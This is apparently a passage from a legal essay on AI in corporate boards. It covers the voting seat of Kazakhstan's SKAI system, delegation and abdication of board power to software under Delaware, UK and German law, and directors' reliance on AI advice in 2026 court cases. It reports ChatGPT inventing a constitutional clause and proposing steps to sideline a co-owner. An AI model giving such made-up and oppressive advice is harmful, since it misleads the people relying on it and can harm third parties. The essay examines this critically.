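The same difficulty exists in a milder form when the board meets in person. Someone has to upload the papers, decide what to ask the system and turn its output into a yes or a no. Suppose the system responds to a proposed loan to a subsidiary with three paragraphs of analysis ending in "acceptable, subject to stronger guarantees". A human director would say whether that meant yes. If the corporate secretary has to interpret it, the secretary may in effect be casting the vote. The fund could reduce this problem by fixing the prompt in advance and making the system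 choose between "for", "against" and "abstain", although whoever wrote the prompt would still have some influence over the answer.

### Why nobody has gone to court

Nobody seems to have sued over SKAI's seat, and there is no sign that Kazakhstan has changed the natural-person rule to allow it. An Al Jazeera article from September 2026, reposted by the Dominican Republic Post as *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), still described SKAI as a board member with voting rights.

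The silence is weak evidence that the appointment was lawful, because hardly anyone is in a position to complain. Article 58 of the joint stock companies law lets two kinds of people challenge a board decision in court. A director can do so if the board broke the rules and the director missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can do so if the unlawful decision also harms the rights or legitimate interests of the company or the shareholder. The government that elected SKAI is Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder, and the fund's directors owe their seats to it. Minority shareholders in the fund's subsidiaries own no shares in the fund itself.

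This could change quickly if directors quarrelled over an expensive decision, or if a new government wanted to escape a deal its predecessor had made. Unicase advises investors who deal with the fund's group to consider getting written assurances of compensation, including for lost profit, in case a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part. It also suggests that buyers of the group's securities ask the fund and the state authorities to confirm that such decisions are lawful. A bank buying a large bond issue can take these precautions at little expense, but a small investor is unlikely to get an answer.

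Reform may come for other reasons. On 1 December 2026 President Tokayev criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors", in Kemelova's paraphrase, and ordered the government to help prepare a package of reforms within a month. The fund got a new chief executive the same day. That package would be a natural opportunity to legalise SKAI's seat or end the pilot.

### When one void vote changes the result

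If a court decided that SKAI had never been a director and struck out its vote, whether the board's decisions survived would depend on the vote count. Under Article 58, each director has one vote, and a decision needs a simple majority of the directors attending, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Samruk-Kazyna's board uses a simple majority, according to *Committees of the Board of Directors*, part of the fund's 2024 annual report.

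In a hypothetical vote on whether to sell a power company, four of the seven members, including SKAI, vote in favour and three vote against, so the board approves the sale. Without SKAI's vote, the result is three to three, which is not a majority, so the sale fails.

A Kazakh company's charter may give the chair the deciding vote in a tie. The decision might still stand, but only if Samruk-Kazyna's charter does so, the prime minister voted for the sale as chair, and a court accepts that the chair can break a tie nobody knew about at the time.

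Now suppose eight members vote and the board approves the sale five to three, with SKAI in the majority. Without SKAI's vote, the result is four to three and the decision stands.

When an even number of members attend, a simple majority must exceed half by at least one vote, so it survives the removal of SKAI and its vote. With eight attending, the board needs five votes, and the remaining four are still a majority of seven. When an odd number attend, the narrowest possible majority is lost if any vote in it is removed. A decision that passes only on the chair's casting vote can also be reversed, because a four-to-four tie with SKAI on the chair's side becomes a three-to-four defeat.

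| Members voting | Result with SKAI in favour | Result without SKAI | Does the decision stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 to 3 | 3 to 3 | No, unless the chair has and uses a casting vote in favour |
| 8 | 5 to 3 | 4 to 3 | Yes |
| 8 | 4 to 4, passed by casting vote | 3 to 4 | No |

Samruk-Kazyna's board has alternated between seven and eight members. It had seven, including SKAI, from 26 September 2025. An eighth joined on 20 December, and KASE's notice counted SKAI among the "eight people" (*Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund*, 2025). The board returned to seven in March 2026 (*Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed*, 2026) and to eight in April (*Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026).

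Although eight members are listed, at most seven can have taken part in the three meetings held before the end of 2025, because the member who joined that December missed all of them.

Quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, is a smaller risk. The charter sets it, but it may not be lower than half of the board. On an eight-member board, four members including SKAI could meet the legal minimum. If SKAI does not count, only three of seven directors are present, too few for a quorum, and the meeting is invalid however they vote. This is unlikely at Samruk-Kazyna, where most of the human directors attended every meeting in 2025.

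A court might also find that discounting the system's vote does not fix the problem, because SKAI's analysis could have persuaded a human director before the vote. But directors' decisions are valid even when they have listened to consultants who are not entitled to vote. Unless the law required the board to deliberate in private, the better view is that only SKAI's vote, not its analysis, is legally harmful.

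A fund that wants SKAI's help without the risk can easily get it by having the secretary record SKAI's recommendation in the minutes and count only the human votes. The board would lose only the ability to let SKAI settle a close vote.

### Should the law allow AI directors?

Some legal scholars want to change the rule. Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (a fiduciary must put another's interests before their own) proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors alongside human ones. Daeenabi would make AI directors optional for companies, and Kelley favours hybrid boards of humans and AI systems. None of these proposals requires a board without people.

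Independent directors exist to check the managers, but they work part-time, get most of their information from those managers and often move in the same circles. An AI independent director is attractive because it could read every contract and would have no personal ties to management and no prospect of consultancy work after leaving the board.

Someone has to build and run an AI director, and at Samruk-Kazyna the company does so itself. The prime minister's office reports in *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* that Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said the fund was developing SKAI as a corporate "AI ecosystem". The board is supposed to supervise the management team that Zhakupov led. Kazakh law allows only one member of that team, its head, to sit on the board, and not as chair, so that managers cannot dominate their own supervisors. If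 managers also choose the data, instructions and updates for an AI director, they may be able to influence a second of the board's seven votes.

Nobody has shown that Samruk-Kazyna's managers have done this. It could be a problem even without bad intentions, because a developer who tests a system against past board decisions will tend to produce one that agrees with past boards. SKAI's archive contains all of the fund's board decisions since 2008, and according to Kemelova, the president now associates the fund with bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption.

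Shareholders elect a human director for a fixed term and can judge how that person votes. If engineers replace an AI director's underlying language model halfway through the term, the board may in effect have a different director without an election. A workable statute would have to give control of the system's configuration to someone outside management, such as a committee of human independent directors, and require shareholders to approve major changes. An outside supplier could run the system instead, but it would have its own interests, particularly if the company was a large customer.

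Requiring loyalty by statute is easier than checking it. Samruk-Kazyna's human directors have to declare conflicts of interest, and they do not vote on matters where they have one. SKAI depends on computers run by Kazakhtelecom, and a human director with an equivalent tie would have to declare it. This raises the question of whether SKAI should abstain when the board discusses Kazakhtelecom. For SKAI to abstain, an independent person would have to notice the conflict, declare it and switch off the vote.

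In the four-to-three vote on the power company, three people and one AI system approved the sale. If the sale turns out to be a disaster, the company can sue only the three people, whereas it could have sued all four members of an all-human majority. It can probably still recover just as much if each of the three is liable for the whole loss.

The problem is worse with several AI directors. On a board of four humans and three AI systems, one human and the three systems could outvote the other three humans. The decision would then pass even though three of the four people who could be held accountable for it had rejected it. The company could insure the systems or set money aside for claims, as supporters of AI directors might suggest. That would pay for losses but, as with AI personhood, would not make the systems vote more carefully.

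Making AI directors optional protects shareholders, who can refuse the option, but it does not remove these difficulties. All of the fund's shareholders consented to SKAI, and investors still had reason to worry about whether the board's decisions were valid. An optional scheme would therefore need a clear rule on validity for the benefit of outsiders, and probably a public register of companies with AI directors.

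The liability objection is weaker against a hybrid board if the law requires every decision to have a majority of the human directors as well as a majority of the whole board. AI votes could then block a decision but never impose one. This is close to the arrangement at Deep Knowledge Ventures, except that the humans there could abandon it at any time. Blocking a decision is usually less dangerous than imposing one, since the board can reconsider later, but a company that urgently needs a loan could fail because AI votes blocked it. Any such law should therefore let a large enough majority of the human directors override the block.

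A vote may add little to what an AI system can do as an adviser. An adviser can warn the board, put its reasons in the minutes and make them embarrassing to ignore, without any change to the rule that directors must be natural persons. The main argument for a vote is that it forces directors to deal with advice they might otherwise ignore. A company could get much of the same effect from a bylaw requiring the board to give written reasons whenever it departs from the system's recommendation.

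Evidence that AI systems make good directors would strengthen the case for reform only if it covered voting as well as analysis. The business school INSEAD has compared simulated boards of AI agents with human ones. Such exercises can test how well a group uses its board papers and argues its way to a decision, but not what happens when managers choose the director's settings or a creditor wants to know whom to sue. SKAI is the nearest thing to a real trial. Publishing how it voted on each item, and how often its vote changed the result, would be far more informative than the attendance record.

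## How much of its decision-making may a board hand to an AI system?

An AI system can make decisions for a company without a seat on the board, because boards delegate most decisions to managers and staff, who can then use software to make them. This delegation is lawful unless the board gives away so much authority that it has abdicated, in which case a court may refuse to uphold the arrangement.

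The leading cases on the difference are about boards that let another person, such as a founder or an appraiser, decide. Applying them to AI means working out which parts of the reasoning depend on the decision-maker being a person.

### Delegation and abdication in Delaware

The words "or under the direction" in section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law allow a board to delegate. Under section 122(5) of the same law, a corporation may appoint officers and agents, but any authority it gives them remains subject to section 141(a).

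In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster traces the modern test to *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Six shareholders had agreed that the eight directors they chose would vote as a block. If seven of the eight could not agree, an arbitrator would decide how they all voted. The court would not enforce an agreement that took away "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgement.

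A shareholder of DSC Communications challenged its chief executive's contract, which let him leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. The trial judge accepted that a board may not "either formally or effectively abdicate" its power, but found that this board had done neither. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), reasoning that every business commitment narrows later choices, as when a company that has decided to make bricks becomes less free to make bottles. The board could still overrule the chief executive, even if the company then had to pay him $20 million.

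In a later case, a chief executive was entitled to as much as $1 billion if two directors lost their seats, and the court let the abdication claim go ahead. A board can therefore "effectively" abdicate its power if using it would have consequences so extreme that the board could not risk them.

Courts are stricter about the most important decisions. In one case that Laster describes, a board let two officers decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, provided they got a minimum price. In another, an appraiser was to set the exchange ratio for a share issue, between a minimum and a maximum. Courts rejected both arrangements despite these limits. The objection in the second case was that the directors had "bound their corporation even before seeing the appraisal". The legislature has since relaxed the rule for share issues, and section 152 now lets a board authorise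 someone else to issue shares if the board fixes the maximum number, the period and the minimum price.

### Moelis and section 122(18)

In 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his written consent for 18 categories of action, which covered almost everything the board could do. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that these consent requirements violated section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law.

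The company argued that all contracts limit a board, so striking down this one would threaten ordinary supply contracts. Laster replied that courts can tell a commercial contract from an arrangement for governing the company, even if some cases are close. Rewriting the consent rights as vetoes would not have helped, because "the power to review is the power to decide".

The Delaware General Assembly responded within five months with *Senate Bill 313* (2024), which created section 122(18). Despite section 141(a), the new section allows a corporation to agree with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions or to obtain someone's consent before acting. Such a contract cannot be enforced against the corporation to the extent that it conflicts with the certificate of incorporation or would be illegal if written into it.

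According to the law firm Morris Nichols' *2024 Amendments to the DGCL & Delaware's Alternative Entity Statutes*, contracts under the new section cannot bind the board or individual directors, and a corporation can opt out in its certificate. Zeberkiewicz (2024) adds that such a contract does not let a shareholder take corporate action alone, though it may provide a remedy if the corporation breaks its promise.

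On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision because the plaintiff had sued too late, nine years after the agreement. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate. The agreement was therefore at most "voidable", meaning valid until a court sets it aside, and delay is a defence to that kind of challenge.

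The Supreme Court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a), and the question was still open in June, when Laster (2026) reviewed the litigation in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* He also noted that section 122(18) does not apply to lawsuits already pending when it took effect. Section 122(18) is the main rule for newer agreements with shareholders. Morris Nichols points out that the older case law still governs management contracts and delegation to officers or agents.

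Courts have begun to apply the new section 122(18), but mostly in disputes over which court or arbitrator should hear a case. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Applies New DGCL § 122(18)* (2026) and Duane Morris' *Arbitrating Internal Affairs Disputes* (2026) describe these decisions. It is less settled how much control a corporation can sign away under the section.

### How much of this applies to software?

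An ordinary board resolution that sets up an AI system is unlikely to be a formal abdication, because the board can repeal it at the next meeting. Ken Moelis could have sued if the board had ignored his consent rights, whereas software has no rights to enforce. In law, the resolution gives authority to the officer who uses the system.

The legal risk comes from promises to people connected with the software, such as its supplier. In the *Bally's* case, a company gave a manager "uninterrupted control" of a casino, its only asset. The board could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that the board's duties required it. The court allowed a challenge to the contract under section 141(a). A five-year contract to follow an AI system's decisions, with a similar exit clause, would be open to the same challenge if the decisions mattered enough. An ordinary software licence with a notice period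 is closer to a supply contract.

Section 122(18) may allow a company to make a promise to a shareholder that a court would not uphold if made to a supplier. For example, a corporation could promise an investor that it will place its cash only where a particular system recommends. The directors would still have to justify the agreement as good for the company, but nothing in the section clearly rules it out. A supplier could not safely rely on the section by buying a few shares, because it covers only contracts with shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. In one of the 2026 cases, the court considered what an "employment agreement" did rather than relying on its label, so calling a software contract a shareholder agreement would probably not bring it within the section.

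The cases about core decisions apply most directly to software, because a valuation model does much the same job as an appraiser. A board that agrees to sell the whole business for whatever price a model sets, above a minimum, has the same problem as the board that left the decision to two officers. Under section 141(c)(2) of the Delaware Code, even a committee of directors cannot change the bylaws or approve a merger that requires a shareholder vote, so presumably software cannot either.

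However, the objection that directors bound the company before seeing the result makes sense only for decisions important enough that the directors should make them personally. Otherwise it would also apply to a ticket machine, which binds its owner to each sale before the owner sees it.

### Independent judgement in the UK and core tasks in Germany

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, except when they act under an agreement that the company has properly made and that restricts their future discretion, or in a way the company's constitution authorises. British companies can therefore limit their directors' future choices by contract without a special rule like Delaware's for shareholders. The directors must still use their own judgement when they make the agreement, and their separate duty of care continues. Delegation does not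 free them from liability, as the Institute of Directors' *Delegation of Authority* stresses.

Under the default articles for private companies, directors may delegate to a "person or committee", and an AI system is neither. A British board would therefore normally authorise a treasurer to use the system, which leaves a person answerable for how it is set up.

German law focuses more on the kind of decision. Under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board of a stock corporation runs the company on its own responsibility. Lawyers read this as reserving core management tasks to the board as a whole, including business strategy, the basic organisation of the company, financial control and senior appointments. Other people, and presumably AI, can prepare these decisions, but the board has to make them itself. A German board could let software place overnight deposits, but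 it would have to decide itself how much risk the company takes with its cash.

The German approach is clearer than the Delaware test in extreme cases. A German board cannot hand strategy to an AI system merely because it can switch the system off later. But the approach is less helpful for thousands of small decisions that together amount to a strategy. For example, a pricing system could gradually move a retailer from cheap goods to luxury ones without any single price change being a core management decision.

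### What can a company constitution add?

A company constitution can set limits that the board cannot change on its own. Its founders or shareholders might reserve matters to the full board, such as acquisitions above a fixed price. They could also reserve the decision to let a system act without human approval, so that a manager cannot change a setting and turn an advisory system into one that makes binding decisions.

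Another clause could make all AI output advisory until an authorised employee adopts it. This needs careful wording, because taken literally it would stop a fraud filter from blocking a stolen card until an employee approved the block. A clause that requires human approval only above a set threshold, for example for spending over $5 million or contracts longer than a year, is easier to apply.

A company's constitution can also let directors delegate more. A British company could adopt an article expressly allowing its directors to act on a system's decisions in specified matters, which would help them comply with the duty to exercise independent judgment under section 173. In Delaware, the certificate of incorporation can give the board's powers to a "person or persons" other than the directors. Software does not qualify as a person, but a company that runs it might.

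In Delaware, whether a clause is valid can depend on whether it is in the bylaws or the certificate of incorporation. As Laster explains, the state's Supreme Court has held that bylaws may regulate how directors decide but may not dictate a substantive decision. A bylaw should therefore be valid if it requires the board to obtain an AI analysis and record its reasons for disagreeing, but not if it requires the board to pay whatever dividend the system recommends. Shareholders who want to ban a particular use of AI would be safer putting the ban in the certificate.

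Statutes invalidate some clauses regardless of which company document contains them. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so a certificate of incorporation could not make an AI system a director. In the UK, section 232 of the Companies Act would void an article that excused directors from liability for negligence in supervising a system. In Germany, the articles of a stock corporation can depart from the statute only where the statute expressly allows it, so they could not transfer core management tasks to software. But they can require the supervisory board's consent for certain types of transaction.

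If directors exceed their powers under the company's constitution, the transaction often remains valid, as with the British bank's £20,000 loan. In the UK, the directors have then breached their duty under section 171 and may have to compensate the company, unless the shareholders ratify their actions. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the transaction, but only before the company is legally committed to it.

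Delaware's section 124 has a similar effect where the corporation itself lacked the power to act. The lack of power does not make the transaction invalid, but a shareholder can sue to stop it and the corporation can claim its losses from the officers or directors responsible. Internal governance arrangements are less secure. In *Moelis*, the Supreme Court still treated acts that the certificate specifically prohibits as potentially void from the start.

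### A treasury system with six limits

Suppose the board of a Delaware manufacturer with $300 million in cash wants an AI system to place deposits with banks for up to 30 days at a time. It passes a resolution authorising the treasurer to use the system on these terms:

- No deposit may exceed $10 million.
- The day's deposits may not exceed $30 million in total.
- The money may go only to eight banks that the board has approved.
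- The treasurer must approve any deposit above $5 million before the system places it.
- The authority expires after 12 months.
- The board, the finance chief or the treasurer can revoke it at any time.

Letting the system place six $5 million deposits a day without asking anyone is plainly delegation. But it would need ten days to place all the cash, so anyone who checks the account each morning has time to stop it.

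If the board removes the approval threshold, the system can place three deposits of $10 million on its own. Companies let human treasurers do the same, and section 141(a) does not require a second person to check the deposits. If the board also removes the limit per deposit, the system could place $30 million with a single bank in a day. That concentrates the risk, but the board can reasonably decide to accept it.

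Removing the daily limit would let the system place all $300 million in under a minute. The board could still revoke the system's authority, but that would not bring back money already tied up for 30 days, and the company might be unable to pay its staff. A court would probably still call this delegation, since the board chose the banks and can end the authority, but the arrangement would be reckless.

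Next, the board removes the list of banks. If it replaces the list with a minimum credit rating, it still decides what counts as safe. If it only tells the system to act in the company's interests, the system decides how much risk to take with all the company's cash. Kahl argues that directors may delegate operations but must keep responsibility for the criteria that guide the company's actions. By that standard, the second instruction starts to look like abdication. The Delaware cases also support this view, but less strongly, because placing cash is less fundamental than selling the whole business.

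An expiry date matters less, because an open-ended delegation is lawful if the board can end it. Treasurers, for example, usually have authority with no end date. A fixed term is still useful because it makes the directors look at the results before they renew the delegation.

The board can give up its right of revocation only by signing a contract, such as one that commits the company to the supplier's system for five years. If that contract set no limits on amounts or banks and offered no realistic exit, it would resemble *Bally's*, and a court could well treat it as abdication. A one-year contract that kept the other limits would look more like the brick-maker's choice. An exit fee of $2 million would make little difference to this company, but a fee of $250 million might make the right to leave worthless.

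### Can a board really take the power back?

Some writers think existing law already fits AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that directors do not have to understand how a model works internally, though they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Directors have always relied on people whose reasoning they could not fully inspect. Kahl likewise expects Delaware's existing oversight rules to cover disputes about automated decisions.

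Others think the formal rules miss how boards lose control. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that algorithms increasingly shape the setting in which directors exercise judgement, and sometimes effectively determine the outcome. On this view, it is no longer safe to assume that a board's decision reflects human judgement. The European Corporate Governance Institute's *Algorithmic Incompetence* describes a "quiet abdication" by boards that adopt systems they do not understand. *Corporate Fiduciary Duty* goes further and treats deference to algorithms as improper delegation, although it argues that AI could become a necessary tool for directors.

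A power that is formally revocable can be very hard to revoke in practice, even when a human holds it. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026) describes how the board of Market Basket, an American grocery chain, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores, and the company nearly went bankrupt. Within months, Demoulas and his sisters had bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion, and he was back in charge.

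In 2025 a new board suspended and later dismissed him. The board had the legal power to remove him on both occasions, but this time the directors had hired advisers and prepared a detailed strategy for keeping control. The court upheld what they did.

A company can become as dependent on an AI system as on a chief executive, even though the system will not lead a walkout. Suppose the manufacturer dismisses the two employees who used to place its deposits. A year later the directors can still revoke the system's authority, but nobody at the company knows how to move the cash. The phrase "effectively abdicate" in *Grimes* gives a court some room to take this into account. However, the court there was considering the cost of breaking with a chief executive, and a court would have to go considerably further to hold that a board had abdicated by letting the company lose the ability to do a job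 without the system.

The critics are therefore right about the practical danger, but that doesn't mean the law needs a new test for every use of AI. A daily limit controls the speed of the treasury system, and keeping trained staff allows the company to switch the system off. The directors can require both safeguards without understanding how the model chooses a bank.

Opacity is a bigger problem when the reasons for a decision matter as much as its size. A board can limit how many job applicants a system rejects each day, but that limit will not show whether the system is rejecting them because of their age. Unless someone examines individual cases, the directors might never learn that they have a reason to revoke the system's authority.

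## What weight does an AI recommendation carry when directors rely on it?

A board can keep every decision for itself and still follow an AI system's recommendation each time. If the directors face a lawsuit over one of those decisions, they will want to argue that they relied on advice. Company law protects some kinds of reliance much better than others.

### How Delaware protects directors who take advice

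The directors' first protection is the business judgment rule. Delaware courts presume that directors decided in good faith, on an informed basis and in the honest belief that the decision served the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut that presumption will nearly always lose, even if the decision badly harmed the company.

Directors who do not inform themselves before making a decision lose the protection of the business judgment rule. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent.

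Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law adds a second protection. Directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely in good faith on "any other person", such as a lawyer or an investment bank, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was selected with reasonable care by or on behalf of the company.

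Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on a report in good faith, but not if they rely on it blindly. The Trans Union directors invoked the section and lost. Their chief executive knew little about the basis for the price, so the court did not treat his talk as a report they could safely rely on.

### Can an AI system meet the conditions?

The good faith condition concerns the director, so it does not matter that software has no intentions. A director who honestly trusts a system can meet the condition. A director probably cannot meet it if they know the system has been wrong about similar questions, or if they rephrase a question until the system gives the answer they wanted.

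The competence condition is harder to meet, because section 141(e) refers to a "person" and an AI system is not one. Directors could argue that they relied on the company that supplied the system, but AI suppliers commonly tell customers to check the output, which makes it difficult to claim that the supplier was giving its professional opinion. Directors might instead argue that a stored AI forecast is one of the company's records. A ledger that software adds up is plausibly a record, but a court would probably hesitate to treat a prediction as one just because someone saved it.

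If a court did overlook the word "person", the AI system's competence would depend on the question it was asked. Three years of accurate sales forecasts may give a company good reason to trust the system's next forecast, but they are no reason to trust its analysis of a merger agreement.

Reasonable care in selection is the easiest condition for a well-run company to meet. It can test a system on past decisions, find out what data it uses and look into the supplier's interests. Montagnani and Passador compare AI suppliers with the conflicted bankers in *Del Monte*, a Delaware case in which the court faulted directors for relying on financial advisers without questioning them properly. However, testing cannot satisfy this condition when a director privately asks a public chatbot, because nobody selected that chatbot on the corporation's behalf.

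### What difference does a human officer make?

A human officer can make a large difference, because directors may rely on an officer's report even if the officer used AI to prepare it. Suppose the manufacturer with the treasury system is thinking of buying one of its suppliers for $80 million. An AI system values the supplier at $90 million, ten times its annual profit of $9 million, and recommends the purchase. But $2 million of that profit came from a single order that will not be repeated. Without that order, the same method gives a value of $70 million, so the price is too high.

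If the finance chief checks the order book, finds the mistake and reports a value of $70 million, the directors can rely on her report. They are probably also protected if she checks properly and still misses the order, because they relied on a competent officer's work and section 141(e) does not require that work to be right.

If the finance chief only forwards the system's output, the report formally comes from an officer, but she knows no more about its basis than Trans Union's chief executive knew about the basis for his price. Directors may still be protected if they reasonably believe that she checked the output, but they are in a weaker position if they know that she did not, or if they never ask about an $80 million purchase. She also carries some risk herself, because section 141(e) protects directors but not officers.

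A shareholder who sues directors must still prove gross negligence, even if the directors have lost the protection of section 141(e). Many Delaware corporations also have a clause in their certificate of incorporation that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. The status of AI advice may therefore matter most when shareholders ask a court to stop a transaction, or when they claim that directors knew the advice was unreliable.

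### The Australian version

Australian law has similar protections. The Chief Justice of New South Wales discussed how they apply to AI in a lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), but his views there do not bind any court.

Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable if the information or advice came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, expert, fellow director or board committee. The director must have acted in good faith and made an "independent assessment" of the advice. Bell points out that the expert must be a person. He adds that if that person used AI, the director may need grounds to believe that the expert is competent at using AI as well as in the subject.

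Bell also asks how a director can independently assess advice when nobody can know the data or reasoning behind it. Often the director can check the conclusion instead. The finance chief in the example needed the supplier's order book rather than an explanation of the model. Checking the conclusion works less well for advice such as "this market will double by 2032", which nobody can check against a document.

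Australia's business judgment rule, in section 180(2), requires directors to inform themselves to the extent they reasonably believe is appropriate, and to rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Australian courts will accept a belief based on unconvincing reasons, but will reject one that no arguable reasoning supports. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use this defence, because the rational belief has to be the director's own.

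This seems right, and it requires little of directors. A director who wrote "the system's valuation looks sensible because two rivals sold for similar prices" would have a reason, even if the comparison was poor, whereas one who wrote only "the system recommends it" would not.

Courts in Australia and Delaware have now heard cases in which directors and executives used AI. Three judgments from 2026 attracted particular attention, though AI was not the legal basis for the result in any of them. A single trial judge decided each case, so higher courts could take a different view.

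### Star Entertainment and the oversized board pack

*ASIC v Bekier* concerned how Star Entertainment, an Australian casino group, handled the risk that criminals were laundering money through its casinos. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that Matt Bekier, the former chief executive, had breached his duty of care in four of the seven instances that ASIC, the companies regulator, had alleged. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) reports that ASIC also proved all three of its claims against the former general counsel. Its case against the former chairman and the non-executive directors failed. *Star's senior lawyer fails to explain away misconduct, court finds* (Lawyers Weekly) reports that the judge later banned Bekier for six years from managing a corporation and ordered him to pay a $700,000 penalty.

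None of these findings depended on anyone's use of AI. AI came up because the directors had argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* recounts that some critical papers had reached them only minutes before a meeting. Justice Lee had little sympathy, since a board can control how much information it receives.

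He accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and he saw nothing wrong with that in itself. He objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*). He wrote that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment" (quoted in AAP, *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*).

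Lawyers call such remarks *obiter*, meaning the judge made them in passing and later courts need not follow them. The general principles he set out on reliance matter more. Directors may rely on managers without checking their work, unless the directors know, or should know, of facts that make that reliance unsafe. But they cannot substitute management's advice for their own attention to an important matter that is the board's responsibility.

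These principles suggest that AI summaries carry a risk directors may overlook. Suppose a manager describes a money-laundering warning on page 212 of the board papers, and a director reads only an AI summary that leaves it out. The director can hardly complain that management hid the problem, because the omission came from a tool the director chose. A court could reasonably ask why nobody on the board read the original page.

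Asking an AI system to suggest questions is safer than relying on its summaries. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, describes a director who gave an AI model news of a takeover and public information about the company. He asked what the investor Warren Buffett and the business scholar Michael Porter might want to know. A silly question wastes a minute of the board's time, but a summary that leaves out a warning could do far more harm, and the directors may not notice the omission.

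### The clause that did not exist

*WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, also reported as *In the matter of Lanmar*, was a dispute between the three directors of an Australian defence consultancy, each of whom controlled a third of the shares through his own company. According to Cole and Cooper's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor became unhappy with the third director, Drew Landes, in early 2025 and asked ChatGPT what to do.

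ChatGPT produced a document called "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an employee. It suggested steps to sideline him, including some that could have breached the two directors' duties, such as diverting business to companies that excluded him. According to Neely, it also relied on a clause in the company's constitution that did not exist.

Over the following months the two directors kept Landes out of a major tender, told the company's bankers not to speak to him and held business meetings without his knowledge. Landes's company sued.

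In July 2026 Justice Black found that the two had acted oppressively, meaning that their conduct was commercially unfair to a shareholder. They had shut Landes out of management without giving his company a reasonable chance to take its money out, and had stopped paying dividends. Their later offers to buy the shares were also unreasonable, because Landes's company would have had to transfer the shares at once but wait at least 18 months to be paid in full. The judge accepted that the two probably believed Landes was performing badly.

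He rejected both sides' valuations, so he could not order them to buy the shares. Instead, he appointed a receiver to sell all of the company's shares on the open market. This meant that Drebber and O'Connor, who had wanted to run the company without Landes, could lose it themselves.

The judge's remark that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" was about how the dispute began. He did not decide that taking advice from AI is unlawful. A solicitor's letter recommending the same steps would not have made them fair to Landes. Section 189 would not have helped either, because it applies to cases about whether a director has performed a duty, and this case was about unfairness to a shareholder.

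But a solicitor would probably have given different advice. Cole and Cooper, whose firm sells such advice, suggest that a reasonable offer for the shares might have resolved the problem even after Landes had been excluded.

The two errors in ChatGPT's advice called for different checks. Anyone could have found the false clause by opening the company's constitution. The other error was more serious and harder to notice, because the whole plan followed from treating a co-owner as a member of staff. Catching it required some knowledge of company law. An officer who only checks that the quotations are accurate may therefore miss the more serious error.

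### Krafton's takeover plan

The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) on 16 March. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised an "earnout", an extra payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so it would owe the full $250 million if revenue reached about $150 million.

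The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty. By May 2025, Krafton expected the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, to trigger an earnout of about $192 million.

Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, thought the company had made a bad deal. On 2 June Maria Park, its head of corporate development, warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed the three for cause, and might face a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and he continued to consult it.

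At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also drafted a plan in case there was no deal. The plan included locking down the studio's publishing rights, preparing material for a legal defence and telling the public that quality and fans' trust came first. Vice Chancellor Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On 1 July it dismissed all three, claiming that they intended to release the game too early.

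Krafton breached the contract by dismissing the three without cause and taking away their operational control. The result would have been the same if Kim had written the plan himself. The business judgment rule did not protect Krafton, because a company is liable for breaking a contract even if its directors decided to do so in good faith.

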